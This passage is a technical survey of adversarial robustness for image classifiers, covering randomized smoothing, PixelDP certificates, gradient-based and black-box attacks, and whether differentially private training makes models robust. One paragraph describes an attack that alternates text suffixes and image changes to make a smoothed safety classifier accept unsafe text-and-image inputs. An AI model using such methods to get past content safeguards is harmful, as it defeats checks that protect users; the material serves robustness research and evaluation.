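For the 1-norm, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0. Standard smoothing, also with uniform noise, reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method certifies almost ten times faster than usual because it calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each image. A guarantee for the approximation holds for the network only if the approximation error is controlled, so the new method's figures are not directly comparable with the others.

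### Sampling cost and the ∞-norm

The formula gives the largest radii when the winner's share of the votes is close to 100%, but proving such a share takes many votes. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy runs to pick the likely winner and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on its share. It assigns all remaining votes to a single rival, so it abstains unless the lower bound is above one half. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million.

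Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 runs. The network was still right on 65% of images, although it abstained on 12%. An attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the winning class's share of the runs so close to a half that the system keeps abstaining, even though the certificate remains true.

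The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in a computer's floating-point numbers can in principle invalidate a certificate.

Tighter analysis has not removed the factor of $\sqrt n$ that weakens certificates in the ∞-norm. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224, a 2-norm radius of 1.0 covers ∞-norm attacks of only two thirds of one brightness step. Researchers often test defences with ∞-norm attacks of eight steps. Certifying against those would require a 2-norm radius of about 12. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, which is about three times the full range of a pixel.

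Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height in pixels lets the defender double the noise and the 2-norm radius without losing accuracy, because averaging each block of four pixels brings the noise back to its original level. The ∞-norm guarantee doesn't improve, because it is the 2-norm radius divided by $\sqrt n$, which also doubles.

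## How noisy, averaged predictions hold up against FGSM, DeepFool and stronger attacks

Lecuyer and colleagues measured PixelDP's accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and PGD attacks but reported none for FGSM or DeepFool. They ran a single-step attack only to check that their iterative attack was stronger. The evidence on FGSM and DeepFool comes from similar defences, which also add noise to an image and combine many predictions but use much less noise and provide no certificates.

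The results depend heavily on how the attacker computes the adversarial examples. Many tests compute them on the undefended network and then pass them through the defence, so the attack doesn't account for the noise. An adaptive attacker includes the noise when computing them.

### Examples computed on the undefended network

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, tested a defence of this kind before PixelDP appeared. They took an ordinary trained network, made 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and returned the label the network predicted most often. The noise in each pixel was uniform, between −0.3 and 0.3 on MNIST and between −0.02 and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. They chose the widest range that did not lower accuracy on unaltered images, which stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 noise has a standard deviation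 of 0.012, about a twentieth of that in PixelDP's network with $r_0=0.1$.

They then computed adversarial examples for 100 images on the undefended network, where all three attacks in the table succeeded every time. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded against the vote. The FGSM sizes are upper limits converted from the ∞-norm.

| Attack | MNIST: average 2-norm | MNIST: success against the vote | CIFAR-10: average 2-norm | CIFAR-10: success against the vote |
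|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.35 | 19% | 0.11 | 16% |
| DeepFool | 2.17 | 34% | 0.16 | 20% |
| FGSM | up to 5.3 | 80% | up to 0.36 | 100% |

FGSM, the crudest of the three attacks, did best against the vote, and the attacks that find the smallest changes did worst. Cao and Gong suggest that a larger change tends to push the image further past the decision boundary, where a little noise is less likely to bring it back.

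The comparison between FGSM and DeepFool is uneven because FGSM had nine attempts per image, one for each wrong label, and succeeded if any of them fooled the vote, while DeepFool had only one attempt. Carlini–Wagner also had nine attempts but did worse than DeepFool. When FGSM had to produce one particular wrong label, the vote reduced its success rate from 38% to 11% on MNIST and from 72% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

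*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) adds a little Gaussian noise to finished FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD examples. The idea is that noise distorts a carefully calculated change. We can use a linear classifier to see how much this protects against DeepFool.

### What noise does to a DeepFool example

In the earlier example, $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-5$ gives the point (1.5, 0.5) a score of 1.5, and the point lies 0.30 from the boundary. DeepFool, with its usual 2% overshoot, moves the point by 0.306 and leaves it 0.006 past the boundary.

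Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to both inputs. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and that part also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The altered point is therefore 0.06 standard deviations past the boundary, and the share of noisy draws with the wrong label is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.006}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(0.06)\approx 0.524 .$$

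A single noisy draw restores the right label 48% of the time, so a defence that uses one draw per image appears to repair almost half of all such examples. Taking a vote over more draws makes the outcome worse:

| Noisy draws in the vote | Chance that the right label wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 25 | 41% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

The wrong label has a small majority, so with enough draws the vote always returns it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that Gaussian smoothing does not change any decision of any two-class linear classifier.

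Using a single draw does not solve the problem, because an attacker can resubmit the same image. After five attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer is $1-0.476^5\approx 98\%$. The title of *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) refers to this kind of weakness.

Certification still helps the defender, because a system that acts only on predictions with a useful certificate would not act on this one. With exact vote shares, the certified radius at the altered point is only 0.006, which is the point's distance from the boundary. With PixelDP's typical 300 runs, the defender could not establish which label was ahead.

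The attacker can get around this by moving the point further past the boundary. At 0.3 past it, the point is three standard deviations into the wrong region, and about 99.9% of noisy draws give the wrong label. That label now has a certified radius of 0.30, which is correct because no smaller change from there would alter the label. But the attack has doubled in length to 0.60, while the original point had a certified radius of only 0.30.

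Averaging predictions over noisy copies can correct adversarial examples in deep networks that it could not correct in a linear classifier, because deep networks have curved decision boundaries. Cao and Gong used Carlini–Wagner attacks to alter an image of the digit 0 so that it was classified as each of the other nine digits. They made 10,000 noisy copies of each altered image. For most of the altered images, the network classified a majority of the copies as 0.

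In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) examined the shape of the decision boundary by moving from an image in roughly a thousand or more random directions until the label changed. From a minimal Carlini–Wagner example, most directions soon led back to the original class, whereas only half would lead back across a flat boundary. In these networks, more than half of the noisy copies therefore return to the correct class, and a majority vote recovers the label.

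### What noise does to an FGSM example

FGSM moves every pixel by a fixed amount, which adds up to a large change in the 2-norm. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ pixel values, so a step of 8/255, a common test size, has a 2-norm of up to

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74 .$$

On MNIST, an FGSM step of 0.3 can have a 2-norm of up to 8.4, but the successful examples in tests by He and colleagues averaged about 6.1. The norm can be below the maximum because pixels with a zero gradient do not change and clipping stops a black pixel from getting darker.

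A change with a 2-norm of 1.74 is far larger than any that PixelDP certified. Its CIFAR-10 network with $r_0=0.1$ certified changes only up to about 0.14. Even an FGSM step of one brightness level, 1/255, can have a 2-norm of up to 0.22. The noisiest network, with $r_0=1.0$, could in theory certify changes up to about 1.45, but it classified only 44.3% of unaltered images correctly.

Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ does not drown out an FGSM step of 8/255, even though the noise in each pixel is about eight times as large. The noise points in a random direction, while the FGSM changes to the pixels all add up along one chosen direction. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The FGSM step is almost seven standard deviations long, whereas the average DeepFool change in Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 test, 0.16, is less than one.

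An input without a certificate may still withstand FGSM, because a single gradient may point in a poor direction when the decision boundary is curved. But the light noise of region-based classification gave almost no protection when He and colleagues tested it with 100 noisy copies per image. On CIFAR-10, with FGSM steps of 8/255, accuracy was 17% without voting over the copies and 16% with it. On MNIST, with steps of 0.3, the vote raised accuracy from 9% to 16%.

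A single gradient step can be the best possible attack in a simple setting. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) study a two-class classifier whose boundary is locally linear. They prove that the Fast Gradient Method, a relative of FGSM, and a form of randomised smoothing are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing strategy alone. One step is enough because the best attack direction does not change along the way. On PixelDP's deep networks, iterative attacks did better than single-step ones.

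### Attacks that take the noise into account

The simplest adaptation is to compute an ordinary adversarial example and continue in the same direction. Cao and Gong tried this with Carlini–Wagner attacks aimed at a particular wrong label. On MNIST, doubling the change raised the success rate against the vote to 64%. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 85%, with 2.8 times the original change. Larger changes reduced success because they moved the image into the region of a third class.

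They also used the attack's own confidence setting, κ, which requires a larger lead for the wrong label. This succeeded 100% of the time against the vote, but the changes to the images had to be about 70% larger than the basic attack's on MNIST and about twice as large on CIFAR-10.

He and colleagues designed a more economical attack, called OptMargin. It looks for the smallest change that fools 20 versions of the image at once: the image itself and 19 copies, each with a fixed random shift $u_i$. In the notation used earlier for the Carlini–Wagner attack, with $y$ as the true label, it minimises

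$$\|v\|_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(Z_y(x+v+u_i)-\max_{j\ne y}Z_j(x+v+u_i),\;0\Big).$$

Once the network misclassifies a copy, that copy's term is zero, so the attack concentrates on the copies still classified correctly. The table compares accuracy on 100 images per data set.

| Images | MNIST, one prediction | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, one prediction | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
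| Minimal Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The vote's accuracy is much higher against the minimal attack than against OptMargin, but this exaggerates the difference in protection, because neither attack has a fixed size limit and any classifier fails if the attacker can make the change large enough. The sizes of the successful changes are more informative. Their average 2-norm was about 0.18 for the minimal attack and 0.25 for OptMargin on CIFAR-10, and about 2.0 and 4.4 on MNIST. The vote therefore forced the attacker to make changes up to 1.4 times as large on CIFAR-10 and up to 2.2 times as large on MNIST.

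Adversarial training increased robustness much more on CIFAR-10. Against a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the minimal attack needed a perturbation with an average 2-norm of 0.83, more than four times the size needed without this training. Adding the vote to this network raised the required size only slightly, to at most 0.89 with OptMargin.

The attack is also computationally practical. OptMargin uses 20 copies where the defender uses 100, although it must process them at every step of its search. The slowest case took about eight minutes per image on a graphics card of the time.

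### Averaging gradients over fresh noise

OptMargin keeps its 19 shifts fixed during the search. The more common method draws fresh noise samples at every step and averages the gradients, so the attacker follows the direction that lowers the average score of the correct class. The random error in the averaged gradient shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so 20 samples reduce it by a factor of about 4.5 and 128 samples by about 11.

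*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) tested its attack on smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of noise draws per step. With one draw, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD computed on the underlying network without noise. It became stronger with more draws, up to about 128, but did not noticeably improve beyond that. An evaluation that uses too few draws can therefore make a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is.

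The attacker must also choose what to average. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the network gives the right class on noisy copy $j$. The usual loss for that copy is $-\ln p_j$, with gradient

$$-\frac{\nabla p_j}{p_j}.$$

An attacker who averages the gradients of the cross-entropy loss over noisy copies of the input weights the gradient of each $p_j$ by $1/p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class on copy $j$. A copy with $p_j=0.01$ therefore gets ninety times the weight of a copy with $p_j=0.9$, and the attacker spends most of the effort on copies that the network already gets wrong. A defence such as PixelDP compares averages of the probabilities themselves, with equal weight for every copy, so a better attack lowers the average of $p_j$ directly.

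*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that even an attack that averages gradients does not fully test a defence, because the defender draws new noise after the attacker has finished. The attack therefore targets a slightly different network from the one that makes the prediction, so the paper classes it as a transfer attack, like one computed on a substitute model. This is a serious problem for defences that use one random run per prediction, as many diffusion-based defences do, but it matters much less when the defender averages many runs, because the average hardly depends on which noise was drawn.

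*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* compared ordinary randomised smoothing with a version that used the same noise for every prediction. Under PGD, the two versions reached the same accuracy with about five noisy copies per prediction, compared with 100 in the original method. Because the fixed version has no randomness, the robustness must come from combining predictions at several points around the image. Evaluators can also test the fixed version to avoid the difficulties of random gradients.

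Robustness also depends on the amount of noise. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used adaptive Carlini–Wagner and PGD attacks to test CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks with internal noise. In one type of network, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ barely reduced accuracy but did not improve robustness. Increasing the noise to $\sigma=0.07$ improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. In the paper's experiments, high robustness required noise in every layer, whereas PixelDP's guarantee requires it in only one.

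### How PixelDP performed

Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images for each network. For the 2-norm, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine rounds of binary search and 100 gradient steps per round, averaging the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step.

They also ran PGD with 15 noise draws per step and 15 random starting points. In the 2-norm, accuracy was a few percentage points higher under PGD than under Carlini–Wagner, so they reported the Carlini–Wagner results. For the ∞-norm, they used PGD.

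The table gives accuracy under attack. It compares the defence with an undefended Inception network on ImageNet, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, and Wong and Kolter's certified defence on SVHN.

| Data set | Norm | Attack size | PixelDP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $r_0=0.1$ | 2 | 0.5 | above 60% | 11% |
| ImageNet, $r_0=0.1$ | 2 | 1.5 | 30% | 0% |
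| ImageNet, $r_0=0.3$ | 2 | 1.5 | above 39% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞ | 0.01 | 69% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | ∞ | 0.06 | 0% | 22% |
| SVHN | 2 | 0.5 | above 55% | below 20% |
| SVHN | ∞ | 0.015 | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| SVHN | ∞ | 0.03 | 22.8% | 32.7% |

On CIFAR-10, PixelDP matched or slightly outperformed Mądry and colleagues' network against 2-norm attacks up to a size of about 1.2. Against ∞-norm attacks, it was 8 percentage points behind at a size of 0.01, and the gap grew for larger attacks. Each comparison favours the network designed for that norm, since Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against ∞-norm attacks and Lecuyer and colleagues built PixelDP for the 2-norm.

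Converting from the ∞-norm to the 2-norm helps explain PixelDP's weakness. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attack with an ∞-norm of 0.01 can have a 2-norm of 0.55, and one with an ∞-norm of 0.06 can have a 2-norm of 3.3. The same applies to FGSM, which uses the whole ∞-norm allowance in one step. PGD is stronger than FGSM, so PixelDP's accuracy under FGSM was probably higher than the ∞-norm figures in the table, but Lecuyer and colleagues did not report it.

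On SVHN, PixelDP's larger network helped it stay ahead under small ∞-norm attacks, but it lost that lead as the attacks grew.

### How far to trust these figures

PixelDP's accuracy under attack is much higher than its certified accuracy. The ImageNet network with $r_0=0.1$ could not certify any predictions against attacks of size 0.5, yet it classified more than 60% of images correctly under attacks of that size. The true robustness lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

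The tighter analysis of Gaussian noise suggests that much of the measured robustness is real. With almost the same noise level, $\sigma=0.25$, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* certified 49% of ImageNet images against perturbations of size 0.5. This shows that this much noise can give real protection at that size, although the figure is not a lower bound for PixelDP, which used a different network.

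Lecuyer and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero on every network as the attacks grew, the attacks did much better than random sampling, and the iterative attack beat its single-step version. These are some of the signs of useful gradients listed earlier. The checks did not include a comparison with black-box attacks.

The small number of noise draws remains a weakness. Lecuyer and colleagues used 20 draws for Carlini–Wagner and 15 for PGD, but in the later CIFAR-10 experiments the attack kept improving up to about 128 draws. Those experiments used other networks and a different attack, so they don't show how much PixelDP's accuracy would fall, but they make it likely that a stronger attack would lower it somewhat.

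PixelDP also lets users act only on predictions with a large enough certificate. On CIFAR-10, requiring a certificate of at least 0.05 kept more than 60% of the predictions, and 93.9% of those were correct. Under 2-norm attacks of up to 1.1, the kept predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison favours PixelDP, however, because it could leave out difficult images while the other network had to classify every image.

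The certificates do not guarantee this result, because attacks of size 1.1 are far larger than 0.05. Here the requirement accepts only predictions with a clear lead, so it rejects examples that barely cross the boundary, like the DeepFool point above. An attacker who goes further past the boundary can obtain a certificate for the wrong label, but Lecuyer and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to do this.

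### Black-box attacks

Noise can make a classifier's answers inconsistent near the decision boundary, where many black-box attacks search. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against leading black-box attacks and found that the settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that defeated the attacks while preserving accuracy.

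The linear example suggests one reason. A small amount of noise can disturb an attack that ends close to the decision boundary, with little loss of accuracy, but it can certify robustness only to small perturbations. Certifying robustness to larger perturbations requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on every image. A defender therefore has to decide whether to aim for provable robustness or for resistance to the attacks people currently use.

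### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests confirm that random changes to an image give little protection alone. *DRIFT* (2025) applied adaptive PGD and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, to several defences that transform the image before classifying it. The attacks used an ∞-norm size of 4/255 and accounted for randomness and steps without usable gradients. JPEG compression and BaRT, which applies random transformations, fell below 10% accuracy on two of the networks, Inception-v3 and DeiT-S. The paper's own defence stayed above 50% on both, but it has not had years of independent testing, as the older defences have. None of these defences uses PixelDP, so the results do not measure the effect of calibrated noise and averaging.

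*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) attacks a smoothed classifier that decides whether a combination of text and image is safe. The attacker wants it to accept an unsafe combination. The attack alternates between adding a suffix to the text and changing the image within a 2-norm limit. At each stage, it estimates the share of noisy copies that the classifier would label "safe", which is the same average that the certificate uses, and tries to increase it.

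If an attack succeeds within the certified limits, there is an error in the proof, the software or the sampling, unless the success is due to the small failure probability that the defender accepted. If it succeeds just outside the limits, the certificate could not have been much larger for that input. If it fails outside them, it remains unknown whether the certificate could have been much larger, as with the ImageNet certificates of Cohen and colleagues.

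Researchers have also begun to test smoothing on models that predict numbers. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) averages the paths that a model predicts from noisy copies of its input. Because the model doesn't choose a label, the guarantee gives a bounded region that contains the averaged prediction, with high probability, under any sufficiently small attack. This guarantee is useful only if the region is small enough for the task. As in the DeepFool example, the noise cancels out if the model is linear, leaving the averaged prediction exactly as sensitive to an attack as the original one.

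## Whether training under differential privacy makes a model robust

Private training adds noise only while a model learns, and its guarantee concerns the training examples. Researchers have also measured whether it makes the model easier or harder for attackers to fool, and their results conflict.

### DP-SGD step by step

Networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The algorithm takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, moves the weights a little way against that gradient, and repeats. In 2016, Martin Abadi and colleagues proposed a private version, DP-SGD. Each of its updates has four steps:

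1. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $b$ examples in the batch.
2. Shorten every gradient whose 2-norm exceeds a threshold $C$ to length $C$. This is called *clipping*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by $b$, multiply by the learning rate $s$, and subtract the result from the weights.

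In symbols,

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{s}{b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\bar g_i+z\Big),$$

where $z$ is the noise. In DP-SGD, σ is the noise level as a multiple of $C$. With $C=1$, for example, clipping turns the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$, so its sensitivity is $C$ and every update is a Gaussian mechanism. With $b=256$, $C=1$ and $\sigma=1.3$, a single example can shift the averaged gradient by at most 0.0039 in the 2-norm, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0051 in each weight. Composition then combines the guarantees for single updates into one for the whole training run, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes.

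The privacy guarantee (ε, δ) depends on σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of updates. It does not depend on $C$ or the learning rate, because the noise grows in proportion to $C$ and the learning rate only rescales a result that is already private. Two models can therefore have the same guarantee even if they were trained with very different values of $C$ and the learning rate.

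### Why the guarantee does not cover a changed test image

Let $A(d)$ be the weights that DP-SGD produces from the training set $d$, and let $S_x$ be the set of all weights with which the network labels the image $x$ as a 7. The privacy inequality gives

$$\Pr[A(d)\in S_x]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(d')\in S_x]+\delta$$

for two training sets that differ in one example. It compares how often training on $d$ and training on $d'$ lead to the answer 7 for the same image. Robustness requires a comparison between $S_x$ and $S_{x'}$, the sets for the original and the altered image, with the training set held fixed. The inequality places no limit on how much those two sets differ.

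Training under differential privacy does not guarantee robustness to adversarial examples. For example, a training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same public network is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero, but the network it returns is still as vulnerable to FGSM as it always was.

Private training adds noise between the training data and the weights. The test image enters the computation after that noise, as it would in PixelDP if a skip connection bypassed the noise layer. *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) treats every query to a released model as post-processing and lists noise at prediction time as a separate tool for purposes such as robustness.

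Since the guarantee does not settle the matter, it depends on what kind of network DP-SGD tends to produce.

### Evidence that private training weakens a model

Tursynbek and colleagues trained a version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits, on MNIST with SGD and separately with DP-SGD. For DP-SGD they set σ to 1.3 and $C$ to 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| MNIST, LeNet | SGD | DP-SGD |
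|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 40 steps, r = 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 40 steps, r = 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Average distance to the boundary, 2-norm | 1.965 | 1.654 |
| Average distance to the boundary, ∞-norm | 0.154 | 0.131 |
| Average accuracy on 31 common corruptions | 90.7% | 74.7% |

Without an attack, the private network was 2.6 percentage points less accurate. Under FGSM the gap was always larger, reaching 15.4 points at an attack size of 0.12.

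The difference between the two networks looks larger in accuracy than in distance to the nearest boundary. Accuracy falls steeply as attacks grow, so a slight difference in the size of attack each network can withstand produces a wide gap in accuracy at some attack sizes and almost none at others. The distances suggest that an attacker needs a change about 15% smaller to fool the private network. Tursynbek and colleagues calculated these distances by applying DeepFool's formula for the nearest boundary once to each test image, without running the full attack.

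That formula treats the boundary as flat, so its distance estimates are probably less accurate for the private network, whose loss was much more curved. In measurements near each of 100 test images, the private network's largest curvature was about 100 times that of the ordinary network. Tursynbek and colleagues count the curvature itself as a sign of weakness, citing earlier work that found strongly curved boundaries in networks that are easy to attack.

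The corruptions in the last row are disturbances such as blur, fog and rotation, which no attacker has chosen. Accuracy on brightened digits fell from 96.7% with SGD to 27.6% with DP-SGD, the largest drop in the study.

Tursynbek and colleagues trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100 and then only the last three layers on CIFAR-10, with σ = 1 and $C=3$. Ordinary accuracy was 81.3% with SGD and 70.1% with DP-SGD. They considered this gap too wide for a useful comparison of accuracy under attack and reported distances to the boundary instead. With DP-SGD, the average distance fell from 0.268 to 0.238 in the ∞-norm and from 0.178 to 0.158 in the 2-norm, about 11% in both. The shortest distance in the ∞-norm can never exceed the shortest distance in the 2-norm, so at least some of these values must be wrong or mislabelled, which makes the CIFAR-10 result weak evidence.

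Tursynbek and colleagues also varied the settings on MNIST. More noise made the network less robust to FGSM, and so did a larger $C$, which also increases the noise. But at $C=3$ and above, accuracy unexpectedly levelled off under strong FGSM attacks, and the plateau rose as $C$ increased. They took this as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict, and suggested that noisy gradients might help training find better solutions.

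### A plateau caused by gradient masking

Boenisch and colleagues tested that explanation. They trained two networks on MNIST, a version of LeNet and a custom convolutional network, with σ between 0 and 3 and $C$ between 1 and 10. Each attack used 1,000 test images that the network had classified correctly, so lower accuracy on unaltered images could not inflate the attack's success rate.

The attacks in the study included PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the *Boundary Attack*, which needs only the model's output labels. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image, while keeping the label wrong. Masked gradients cannot stop it because it does not use gradients.

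The table shows the 2-norm of the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to fool the network every time, and the Boundary Attack's success rate with changes whose 2-norm is at most 1. The networks in rows with σ = 0 were trained with clipping but no noise, so they are not private.

| Training | LeNet: Carlini–Wagner | LeNet: Boundary Attack | Custom: Carlini–Wagner | Custom: Boundary Attack |
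|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 1.24 | 26.0% |
| σ = 0, C = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 0.29 | 98.3% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

The custom networks with $C=10$ and σ = 2 or 3 appeared fairly robust under PGD, but the Boundary Attack fooled them more than 90% of the time at size 1 and every time at size 2. At an attack size of 0.3, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps without reaching 100%, and it levelled off similarly as the attack size increased. The two attacks use different norms, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but PGD's plateau is itself one of the signs of gradient masking.

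Boenisch and colleagues then found that more of the gradients inside the private networks were exactly zero than after ordinary training. In the private version of the custom network, the remaining gradients ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. A zero gradient gives PGD no direction to follow, and extreme values can cause numerical errors.

They also tested adversarial examples made on one network against another. The networks with the plateau were among the most vulnerable to examples from other networks, so adversarial examples existed near the original images even though PGD could not find them. In general, examples made on an ordinary network fooled private networks more often than the reverse. Examples made on private networks with a small $C$ fooled other private networks even more often.

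Masked gradients can also make a model look more robust than it is under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Boenisch and colleagues deliberately masked the gradients of three custom networks by training them privately with σ = 2, values of $C$ from 5 to 7, and 20 to 50 passes through the training data. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool these networks every time, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. But with changes of up to 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded against them 81% to 95% of the time, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

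*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a later overview, mislabels one of these results. It reports examples in which DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference attacks from 19% to 95%. Such attacks try to find out whether a record was in the training data, which is what private training protects against. These figures match the Boundary Attack's success against the ordinary network and against one of the three networks trained to show gradient masking.

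Boenisch and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD makes models less robust. Their results with $C=10$ and noise strongly support this, but the evidence with $C=1$ is mixed. LeNet became somewhat easier to attack by most measures, but the Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to fool the custom network with σ = 1.3 than to fool the ordinary version. The Boundary Attack's success rate against the custom network, with changes of up to 2, also fell from 83.2% to 70.9%. At σ = 1.3, the networks with $C=1$ and $C=10$ have the same privacy guarantee, but with changes of up to 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded four times as often against the network with $C=10$.

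### Evidence that private models can be robust

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, centre their argument on the clipping threshold and learning rate. They claim that earlier studies found private models to be fragile because these settings were poorly chosen for robustness.

The main experiment used SimCLRv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, with only a final linear layer trained on CIFAR-10. The "accurate" models used settings from earlier work that gave the highest ordinary accuracy, while the "robust" models used settings found by searching for the highest accuracy under PGD at an attack size of 2/255. All the private models in the table have ε = 2, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps in the ∞-norm.

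| CIFAR-10 | No attack | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, accurate settings | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, robust settings | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, accurate settings | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust settings | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

With robust settings, the private model was 15 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one at an attack size of 4/255. In the 2-norm, its accuracy was 72.0% at an attack size of 0.5, against 63.3% for the ordinary model. With accurate settings, the private model was much more fragile than the ordinary one. Models with the same privacy guarantee can therefore have an accuracy under attack of 69% or almost zero.

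The learning rate alone had a large effect on robustness. In private models whose gradients all had the same length after clipping, raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased ordinary accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. Tuning a private model only for ordinary accuracy could therefore leave it very vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The private model led the ordinary one by only 1.3 points at 2/255, the attack size for which Bu and Zhang tuned both models. Its lead was wide at larger attack sizes, but they had not tuned the ordinary model for those. Adversarial training without privacy gave more robustness than private training at every attack size and reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs by less.

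Bu and Zhang offer a theory of how clipping can make a model more robust. Suppose a single number describes each input, and the two classes have averages of −1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8. The boundary with the fewest errors lies at about −0.50, close to the narrow class, because the other class is so spread out. An attacker who can move every input by 0.3 pushes many members of the narrow class across this boundary, raising the error rate from 1.8% to 11.2%. Moving the boundary to −0.29 raises the error rate without an attack slightly, to 2.7%, but lowers the rate under attack to 6.4%.

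Ordinary training moves the boundary towards −0.50 because inputs from the wide class have larger gradients in total. Clipping with a very small $C$ makes every input's gradient the same size, so the two classes can balance at the more robust position. Bu and Zhang prove that a private classifier whose boundary has shifted in this direction is the most robust linear classifier for some attack size. The proof covers a model that learns only the position of the boundary. Their explanation of why training reaches such a position leaves out the noise and shows only that training can stop there, not that it will.

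They also tested networks on other data sets:

- On Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes, a small convolutional network with ε = 2 kept 46.1% accuracy under PGD at a 2-norm of 0.5, against 25.2% for the ordinary one. Its settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for ordinary accuracy.
- On MNIST, the private network with ε = 2 was slightly worse than the ordinary one for attacks with a 2-norm of up to 1 and slightly better at 2.
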